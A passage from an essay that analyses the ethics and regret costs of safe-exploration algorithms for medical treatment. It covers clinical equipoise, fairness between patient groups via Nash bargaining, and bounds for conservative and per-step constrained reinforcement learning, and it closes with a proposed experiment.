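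It doesn't allow the draw between Y and Z, however, because Freedman requires equipoise between all the treatments in a trial, and researchers must drop any that is inferior. If experts agree that Z is worse than the default, a good chance of getting Y instead doesn't justify including Z. A randomised trial is acceptable because each treatment in it is acceptable, so Freedman's requirement is closer to the ex-post rule. The optimistic policy in EpsMix might pass this test if experts disagreed about it, and the one-in-six chance would then be an extra precaution.

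Clinical equipoise doesn't remove every conflict for the individual doctor. *In the Literature*, a 2004 commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, considers a doctor who must form an independent judgement while the profession is divided. That judgement would rest on the same personal grounds that made individual opinion unreliable.

Consent might justify a lottery even without equipoise. Freedman discusses Schafer's argument that a trial may proceed if the patient agrees, since the choice of treatment is ultimately the patient's. Freedman replies that a competent doctor doesn't offer a treatment they judge inferior, even if the patient would take it. Meier thought most people would give up a modest expected gain so that researchers could learn something valuable. Freedman doubts that enough patients would volunteer, especially among the very ill, or that their doctors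 would agree.

The doubt about volunteers is a prediction that a hospital could test by asking its patients. If enough of them agreed, only the point about professional duty would remain. But Meier's argument covers modest losses, such as a fall from 8 to 7.5, and gives much less support to a policy that might be worth 4 instead of 10.

Marquis suggested that current research practice might need an ethics that justifies conscripting patients. Freedman answered that conscription might keep trials going but would hardly justify them. A hospital that lets software assign treatments by lottery without telling its patients is effectively conscripting them.

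### Sharing the burden between groups

The argument for lotteries assumes that everyone has the same chance of losing, but an algorithm that minimises total regret may not ensure this. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In medical terms, both groups can take a new drug, and each also has its own drug with a known value, 0.5 for the worse-off group and 0.7 for the better-off group. The new drug is worth 0, but the hospital doesn't know that yet. A worse-off patient loses 0.5 by testing it and a better-off patient loses 0.7, so total regret is lowest if the worse-off group does all the testing.

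A standard optimistic algorithm produces this division unintentionally. The upper confidence bound for the new drug rises over time. Whenever it passes 0.5, the next patient from the worse-off group gets the drug and the bound falls. It almost never reaches 0.7, so after an early period the better-off group hardly ever tests the drug but still benefits from the results. Baek and Farias prove that this happens whenever each group has a fixed list of options and one group's best option is worth less than every other group's. Any algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone.

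Their remedy comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. They measure each group's gain as the regret it avoids by sharing data with the others, and choose the policy that maximises

$$\sum_g \log\left( R_g^{\text{alone}} - R_g \right),$$

where $R_g$ is the regret of group $g$. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a group's gain approaches zero, so every group must gain something. Their formulas give these results for the two groups, in units that grow with the logarithm of the number of patients:

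| | Worse-off group's regret | Better-off group's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash's solution | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Under Nash's solution, the better-off group does about a quarter of the tests. Total regret is 10% higher in the long run and was 4.7% higher in a simulation of 3,000 rounds. The algorithm that achieves this, PF-UCB, counts the tests each group has done. It gives a patient a promising but uncertain option only if the patient's group has done less than its share, and otherwise picks the option with the best results so far.

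Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They fitted a model to the records and calculated the long-run regret of three race groups, labelled A, B and C. When total regret was minimised, group B gained 69.2 from shared data and group C only 7.6. Under Nash's solution, they gained 49.4 and 24.6, and the total gain fell by just 0.8%. When patients were grouped by age instead, Nash's solution gave those under 70 somewhat more and reduced the total gain by about 6%. The loss was larger in one deliberately lopsided family of simulated problems with 50 groups, where fairness typically cut the total gain by about half.

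Nash's solution stops an algorithm from concentrating experiments on whichever group would lose least from them, but it does not limit the loss to each person. It averages losses within each group, so one member of group C may suffer a serious bleed while the others benefit. It also compares each group's result with what the group would have achieved by learning alone, which can involve dangerous experiments. A hospital would need a separate limit on what any patient may receive, and could then use Nash's solution to share out the remaining experiments.

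### When an acceptable chance is enough

A guarantee before the draw is usually enough for a driver, because a bad route adds only a few minutes and the same driver uses the app again the next day. Over 100 separate draws, each with a 60% chance of an option worth 10 and a 40% chance of one worth 5, a person's average would nearly always be within half a point of 8. Good and bad draws then offset each other for the same person, who also benefits from the routes that others have tested.

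A patient with sepsis is in the opposite position. The patient faces the draw once and may die of the result, and most of what the hospital learns will help other people. Many of these patients are too ill to consent. Bahar and colleagues mention health care and banking as fields where it may be impossible to offer anything less than a delegate.

Long-term treatment falls in between. A patient who takes warfarin for years can return to the usual dose after a mild problem and may benefit from what the doctors learn, but a badly wrong dose can do lasting harm. A lottery between two slightly different doses would be much easier to defend than one that included a dose most experts consider dangerous.

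Consent also means more if the patient can still leave after the draw. Anyone who learns they have drawn Z will then switch to the default, unless they want to help later patients. Those who stay have agreed to the treatment as well as the lottery. Letting patients leave protects them about as well as the ex-post rule, but the hospital learns about Z only from volunteers.

The two rules differ only when a decent treatment already exists. If the best available drug saves one patient in twenty, almost any plausible new drug is expected to do at least as well, so a hospital can try it without a lottery.

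## How much learning the stricter guarantees cost

A rule that protects today's patient can leave later patients worse off. If the hospital is allowed to try a new treatment only rarely, it takes longer to discover that the treatment is better, and more patients receive the worse one in the meantime. Regret includes both these losses and those from failed experiments, so it can be used to compare the total loss under each guarantee.

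Theorists bound regret from above and below. An upper bound is a total that a particular algorithm will, with high probability, not exceed on any task of a given size. A lower bound is a total that every algorithm must reach on at least one such task. The lowest worst-case regret possible under a given safety guarantee lies between these bounds.

### Added terms and factors

*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves the first lower bound for a guarantee on the running total in tasks with many steps, and a matching upper bound. The table compares their result with the bounds for the other methods, leaving out constants and logarithms.

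$K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, and $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions. The reward per step is at most 1, so the total reward per episode is at most $H$. $\Delta$ is the gap in value between the baseline and the best policy, and $\kappa$ is the loss the guarantee allows. Under a cumulative guarantee, each baseline episode adds $\kappa = \alpha V_1^{\pi_b}$ to the shared budget. For StepMix, $\kappa$ is the budget for a single episode. For DOPE and OptPess-LP, which limit a separate cost, $\kappa$ is how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit. The per-step budget is $\eta$, as before. The last column gives the totals for a task with ten states, five actions and ten steps, where $\Delta = 2$ and $\kappa = \eta = 1$.

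| Method | Where the guarantee holds | Bound on regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Nowhere | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | $224\sqrt{K}$ |
| Budget-Exploration | Running total | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + \frac{H^3SA\Delta}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta)}$ | $224\sqrt{K}$ + 33,000 |
| StepMix | Every episode | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right)$ | $224\sqrt{K}$ + 1.6 million |
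| DOPE | Every episode, separate cost | $\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^2AK}$ | $22{,}400\sqrt{K}$ |
| OptPess-LP | Every episode, separate cost | $\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(\kappa,\kappa^2)}$ | $70{,}700\sqrt{K}$ + 500 million |
| Xu and colleagues | Every step | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^2S^2A + \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{H^7S^2AK}$ | $70{,}900\sqrt{K}$ + 50,000 |

The cumulative guarantee adds a fixed 33,000 to the regret, which is about 15% of ordinary learning's regret after a million patients and 1.5% after 100 million. DOPE's regret bound is 100 times the ordinary one at any number of patients, so a hospital relying on it would need 10,000 times as many patients to reach the same average loss per patient.

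Even a fixed loss may be large compared with any realistic number of patients. Li and colleagues attribute only the last term of StepMix's bound to the constraint, and in the example that term is 1.1 million. Ordinary learning would take about 24 million patients to lose as much. No hospital will treat that many people for sepsis, so it hardly helps that the term stops mattering in the long run.

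The added regret also stays constant only if the permitted fractional loss $\alpha$ does. Wu and colleagues consider a firm that sets a stricter limit when it plans over more rounds. If $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds, the added regret can grow as $\sqrt{n}$. This is the same rate as the regret from learning itself, so the added regret does not become negligible by comparison as $n$ grows.

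### What the running total requires

The lower bound of Yang and colleagues follows from a short calculation about the budget. Suppose that ordinary learning loses at least $\xi\sqrt{t}$ over $t$ exploratory episodes, where $\xi^2 = H^3SA$. The constraint requires an average result no more than $\Delta+\kappa$ below the best policy, so after $t$ exploratory episodes the learner is short by

$$\xi\sqrt{t} - (\Delta+\kappa)\,t .$$

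The shortfall grows while the learner makes early mistakes, then shrinks because the learner does better than the constraint requires. It peaks at $\xi^2/\big(4(\Delta+\kappa)\big)$. Baseline episodes must cover this peak, and each contributes only $\kappa$, so the hospital needs at least $\xi^2/\big(4\kappa(\kappa+\Delta)\big)$ of them. Each loses $\Delta$ compared with the best policy. Multiplying this loss by the number of baseline episodes gives the added term in the table, apart from the factor of 4.

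In the example, the shortfall peaks at 4,167 after about 1,400 exploratory patients. The hospital must treat 4,167 patients with the baseline to offset it, at a total loss of 8,333. After that, exploration requires no more baseline treatment. If the baseline is already the best policy, both $\Delta$ and the added term are zero.

Saving for the peak takes a much smaller budget than saving for everything that could go wrong. Wu and colleagues reject the plan of saving enough in advance for the whole run's worst-case regret. In the example, that plan would require about 224,000 for a million patients and 2.24 million for 100 million, so it multiplies the regret by a factor. Budget-Exploration also plays the baseline first and learns afterwards, but it saves only enough for the peak, and it requires $\Delta$ in advance. Yang and colleagues give a second algorithm that instead estimates its budget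 before every episode and has a bound of the same order.

### Checking at all times or only at the end

For bandits whose arms have fixed reward distributions, Wu and colleagues show that requiring a constraint to hold after every round, rather than only after the last, does not change the best possible regret guarantee, apart from constants and logarithms. Their lower bound on regret applies to any algorithm whose total reward is high enough at the end, and Conservative UCB nearly matches it while keeping the total high enough after every round.

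This result is for the worst case, and the added term matters only in fairly short runs. With four alternatives, a baseline worth 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the term is $4/0.05 = 80$, again ignoring constants. Ordinary regret of $\sqrt{4n}$ exceeds that after 1,600 rounds.

Wu and colleagues expect a constraint in every round to give much worse results in practice than one that applies only at the end, because the learner can't explore early. They compared Conservative UCB, which has to meet the target in every round, with Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet it only at the end. The baseline had an average reward of 0.5, the best arm 0.6 and three others 0.4, and results were averaged over about 4,000 runs. Unbalanced MOSS had very low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter constraint, since the two algorithms also explore differently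 and Unbalanced MOSS meets its target only on average. But it agrees with the experiments of Garcelon and colleagues, in which checking the constraint less often brought a learner closer to unconstrained performance.

The result may not extend beyond fixed distributions. If an adversary chooses the rewards, the added term in the bound of Wu and colleagues contains $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. With the numbers above, this factor is 400 instead of 20. They do not establish whether the larger factor comes from the problem itself, their algorithm or their proof.

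A stricter constraint can even have a smaller bound. Du and colleagues guarantee the rewards a learner actually receives, and their added term doesn't grow with the number of rounds, whereas the earlier term grew slowly through a logarithm. This requires knowing much more about the baseline's reward than a hospital usually does.

### Does a floor for every patient cost about the same?

Li and colleagues say that their per-episode constraint "does not compromise the learning performance". They describe StepMix's added term as a small constant factor away from the lower bound for the cumulative guarantee. In their summary table, the two terms are proportional to $\Delta/\kappa^2$ and $\Delta/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta))$, so the ratio between them is

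$$\frac{\Delta/\kappa^2}{\Delta/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta))} = 1 + \frac{\Delta}{\kappa}.$$

With $\Delta = 2$, the ratio is 3 at $\kappa = 1$, 5 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 21 at $\kappa = 0.1$. It doesn't depend on the number of patients, but it varies between hospitals and is largest for one with a mediocre baseline and a strict floor.

The summary table also leaves out a part of the theorem, the term with $S/\kappa$. When it is included, the ratio becomes

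$$\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\kappa}\right)(1+S\kappa).$$

For ten states, the ratio is 33 at $\kappa = 1$ and 30 at $\kappa = 0.5$. A larger $\kappa$ reduces the first bracket and increases the second, so no choice of $\kappa$ brings the ratio much below 30 with these values of $\Delta$ and $S$. With the 750 states of the sepsis simulation, the ratio never falls below about 1,600.

If the hospital has to learn its baseline from records, the theorem replaces $\kappa$ with half the doctors' margin above the floor and adds that half to $\Delta$. At $\Delta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, this makes the part with $1/\kappa^2$ five times as large.

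The 30-fold ratio compares what one algorithm provably achieves with what no algorithm can beat, so it doesn't prove that protecting every patient sacrifices 30 times as much learning as protecting the average. The real difference could be anywhere below that. The formula for StepMix is clearly too high in some cases. As Li and colleagues point out, a floor of zero allows every policy, so the constraint doesn't reduce learning, but the general formula still gives a positive number.

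The hidden constants are far larger than these ratios. In the proof for StepMix, small estimation errors can grow by a factor of $1+13/H$ at each step, and the proof bounds their total growth over $H$ steps by the upper limit, $e^{13}$, or about 440,000. For a three-step episode, the total factor is only about 150. "Near-optimal" therefore describes how the regret grows, and a hospital can't use the bound to calculate how many patients it will need.

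There is also some doubt about whether the cumulative lower bound carries over. Li and colleagues argue that it applies to their problem automatically because their constraint is stricter, but the two settings differ. In the setting of Yang and colleagues, running the baseline gives a fixed reward and ends the episode at once, so the learner gets no information about the rest of the task. In StepMix's setting, the baseline passes through the same states as the other policies and produces useful data. One could probably recreate the harder case by adding a first action that leads to a state with a known reward and nothing to learn, so the bound probably still holds for the worst tasks. The unavoidable loss may be smaller in tasks where the baseline produces useful data.

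### Why a limit on a separate cost multiplies the regret

DOPE and OptPess-LP also give every patient a guarantee, but their bounds contain multiplicative factors instead of added terms. This is partly because both choose policies by linear programming, and Li and colleagues explain that the tighter confidence intervals they use for StepMix would not fit into a linear programme. Bura and colleagues reduced the bound of Liu and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ by being optimistic about transitions as well as rewards, so at least some of the original factor came from the method.

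But a limit on a separate cost is probably inherently harder to learn under. The best policy is worth more than a floor set below the baseline, so once the estimates are good enough, the floor no longer affects the learner's choices. With a separate cost, the best permitted policy often lies exactly on the limit, and every remaining error reduces the reward. In the example of the mild and strong drugs, the best policy chooses between them by a fair coin toss. If the hospital overestimates both costs by 0.1, it can give the strong drug to only 45% of patients, and the average reward falls from 6 to 5.8. An error of 0.01 still lowers the average reward by 0.02.

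The margin $\kappa$ appears in the denominator for the same reason. To lower the expected cost by $\varepsilon$, the learner can replace the best policy with the safe one for a share $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the patients. That share is large if the safe policy's expected cost is barely below the limit.

A bound that grows as $\sqrt{K}$ doesn't guarantee fast learning in practice. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes for a very long time, rather than quickly slowing to the $\sqrt{K}$ rate. This is consistent with the theorem, because early on the bound is higher than the largest possible loss.

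### Is the per-step price negligible?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the price of their constraint is "negligible", by which they mean a constant factor that doesn't depend on the length of the run. Their theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes by

$$20HL\sqrt{SAHN} + 250H^2S^2AL^2 + \frac{960H^3S}{\eta}\sqrt{2ALHN},$$

where $L$ is a logarithm that grows slowly with $N$. The first two terms come from UCBVI, on which their algorithm builds. The last is the price of the constraint. It grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so it doesn't fade, and halving a patient's budget doubles it. The short version of the theorem, $H^3\sqrt{SAT}$ with $T = HN$, hides this because it leaves out $\eta$. It is also too small by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ to cover the last term.

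In the example with ten states, five actions, ten steps and $\eta = 1$, the last term is more than 2,000 times the first. No learner can lose more than $H$ per episode, or $10N$ in total, and the printed bound falls below that limit only after several quadrillion episodes. With one patient per episode, that is over 100,000 times the population of the world. The example slightly understates the problem, because longer episodes make the bound worse and ten steps are too few, with ten states, to meet the proof's assumption about how quickly policies reach every state.

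A constant factor of this size is not negligible, but the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm is slow. It gives only an upper bound on the regret, and the actual regret may be much lower. The bound is loose in at least one obvious place. When the budget interrupts an exploratory run, the proof assumes that each extra episode loses the maximum of 10. But the constraint keeps each patient's expected result within 1 of the baseline's, so if the baseline is 2 below the best policy, the patient's expected loss is at most 3.

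Even the part of the bound unrelated to safety is very loose. Without the last term, the bound would still take billions of episodes to fall below $10N$ in this small task, and UCBVI learns much faster than that in simulations. The number of episodes needed for the full bound to fall that low grows with $S^2H^5A$. The sepsis simulation has 750 states and 20 steps, so the bound would require at least 180,000 times as many episodes there as in the example if the number of actions and the budget stayed the same. The per-step algorithm still learned in that simulation, even though the theorem's assumptions do not hold there.

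The claim that the stricter guarantee adds negligible regret therefore rests on the simulations. In the sepsis task, the algorithm's regret moved closer to that of the less restricted learners as the budget increased, but there were too few runs to show how the added regret depends on the budget, the baseline or the episode length. Xu and colleagues don't prove a lower bound, and Yang and colleagues' lower bound doesn't carry over directly because it assumes a fixed baseline of known value.

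### An experiment that would settle the question

Xu and colleagues didn't test any per-episode methods, and Li and colleagues didn't test any cumulative or per-step methods. Their results can't be combined because the two studies used different tasks, baselines and budgets.

A useful experiment would give every learner the same past data, confidence intervals and optimistic policy, and change only the constraint:

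| Version | What must stay within $\kappa$ of the baseline | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | The average over all episodes so far | Fixed |
| 3 | Each episode, before any random draw | Fixed |
| 4 | Each episode, after the draw | Fixed |
| 5 | The reward deficit at every step | Fixed |
| 6 | The reward deficit at every step | Updated with the data |

From version 2 to version 5, each constraint implies the ones before it, so any additional regret comes from the extra protection, provided the algorithms use their budgets equally well. Version 6 is separate because Xu and colleagues switched both from episodes to steps and from a fixed baseline to a moving one. Comparing versions 5 and 6 would show which of the two versions affects learning more.

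The tasks should be small enough to calculate every policy's true value, so that the experimenters can count violations exactly and simulate millions of episodes. Subtracting version 1's regret from each other version's regret would show whether the extra regret levels off, as it would with an added term, or keeps growing with $\sqrt{K}$, as it would with a multiplying factor. The run would have to be long enough to distinguish these two patterns.

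Varying $\kappa$ would test the formulas. With ten states and $\Delta = 2$, halving $\kappa$, the tolerated loss, from 0.05 to 0.025 should roughly double the regret added by the cumulative guarantee, while the bound for StepMix more than triples. If the measured regret added by version 3 or 4 only doubled, the bound would probably overstate the regret from the per-episode floor. Larger values of $\kappa$ would be less informative, because both formulas rise by a factor of between 2 and 2.5 when $\kappa$ is halved from 1 to 0.5.

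In at least one task, the best treatment should be reachable only through several doses that each cause a small loss, as in the earlier example of a benefit that appears only in the sixth period. The experimenters could then vary how often patients on the baseline reach the states where exploration stopped. The per-step method should do well when patients reach those states often and badly when they rarely do, and a hospital would most need to know the size of that difference.

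Each version would need far more runs than the four to ten in the published experiments. Showing with 95% confidence that a guarantee fails in fewer than 5% of runs requires 59 runs with no failures.

It would also help to repeat the experiments with learners that check the constraint using the true values, as Garcelon and colleagues did for bandits. If pessimistic estimates again caused most of the extra regret, better statistical methods could greatly reduce the regret added by the per-episode and per-step guarantees without weakening the protection they provide.
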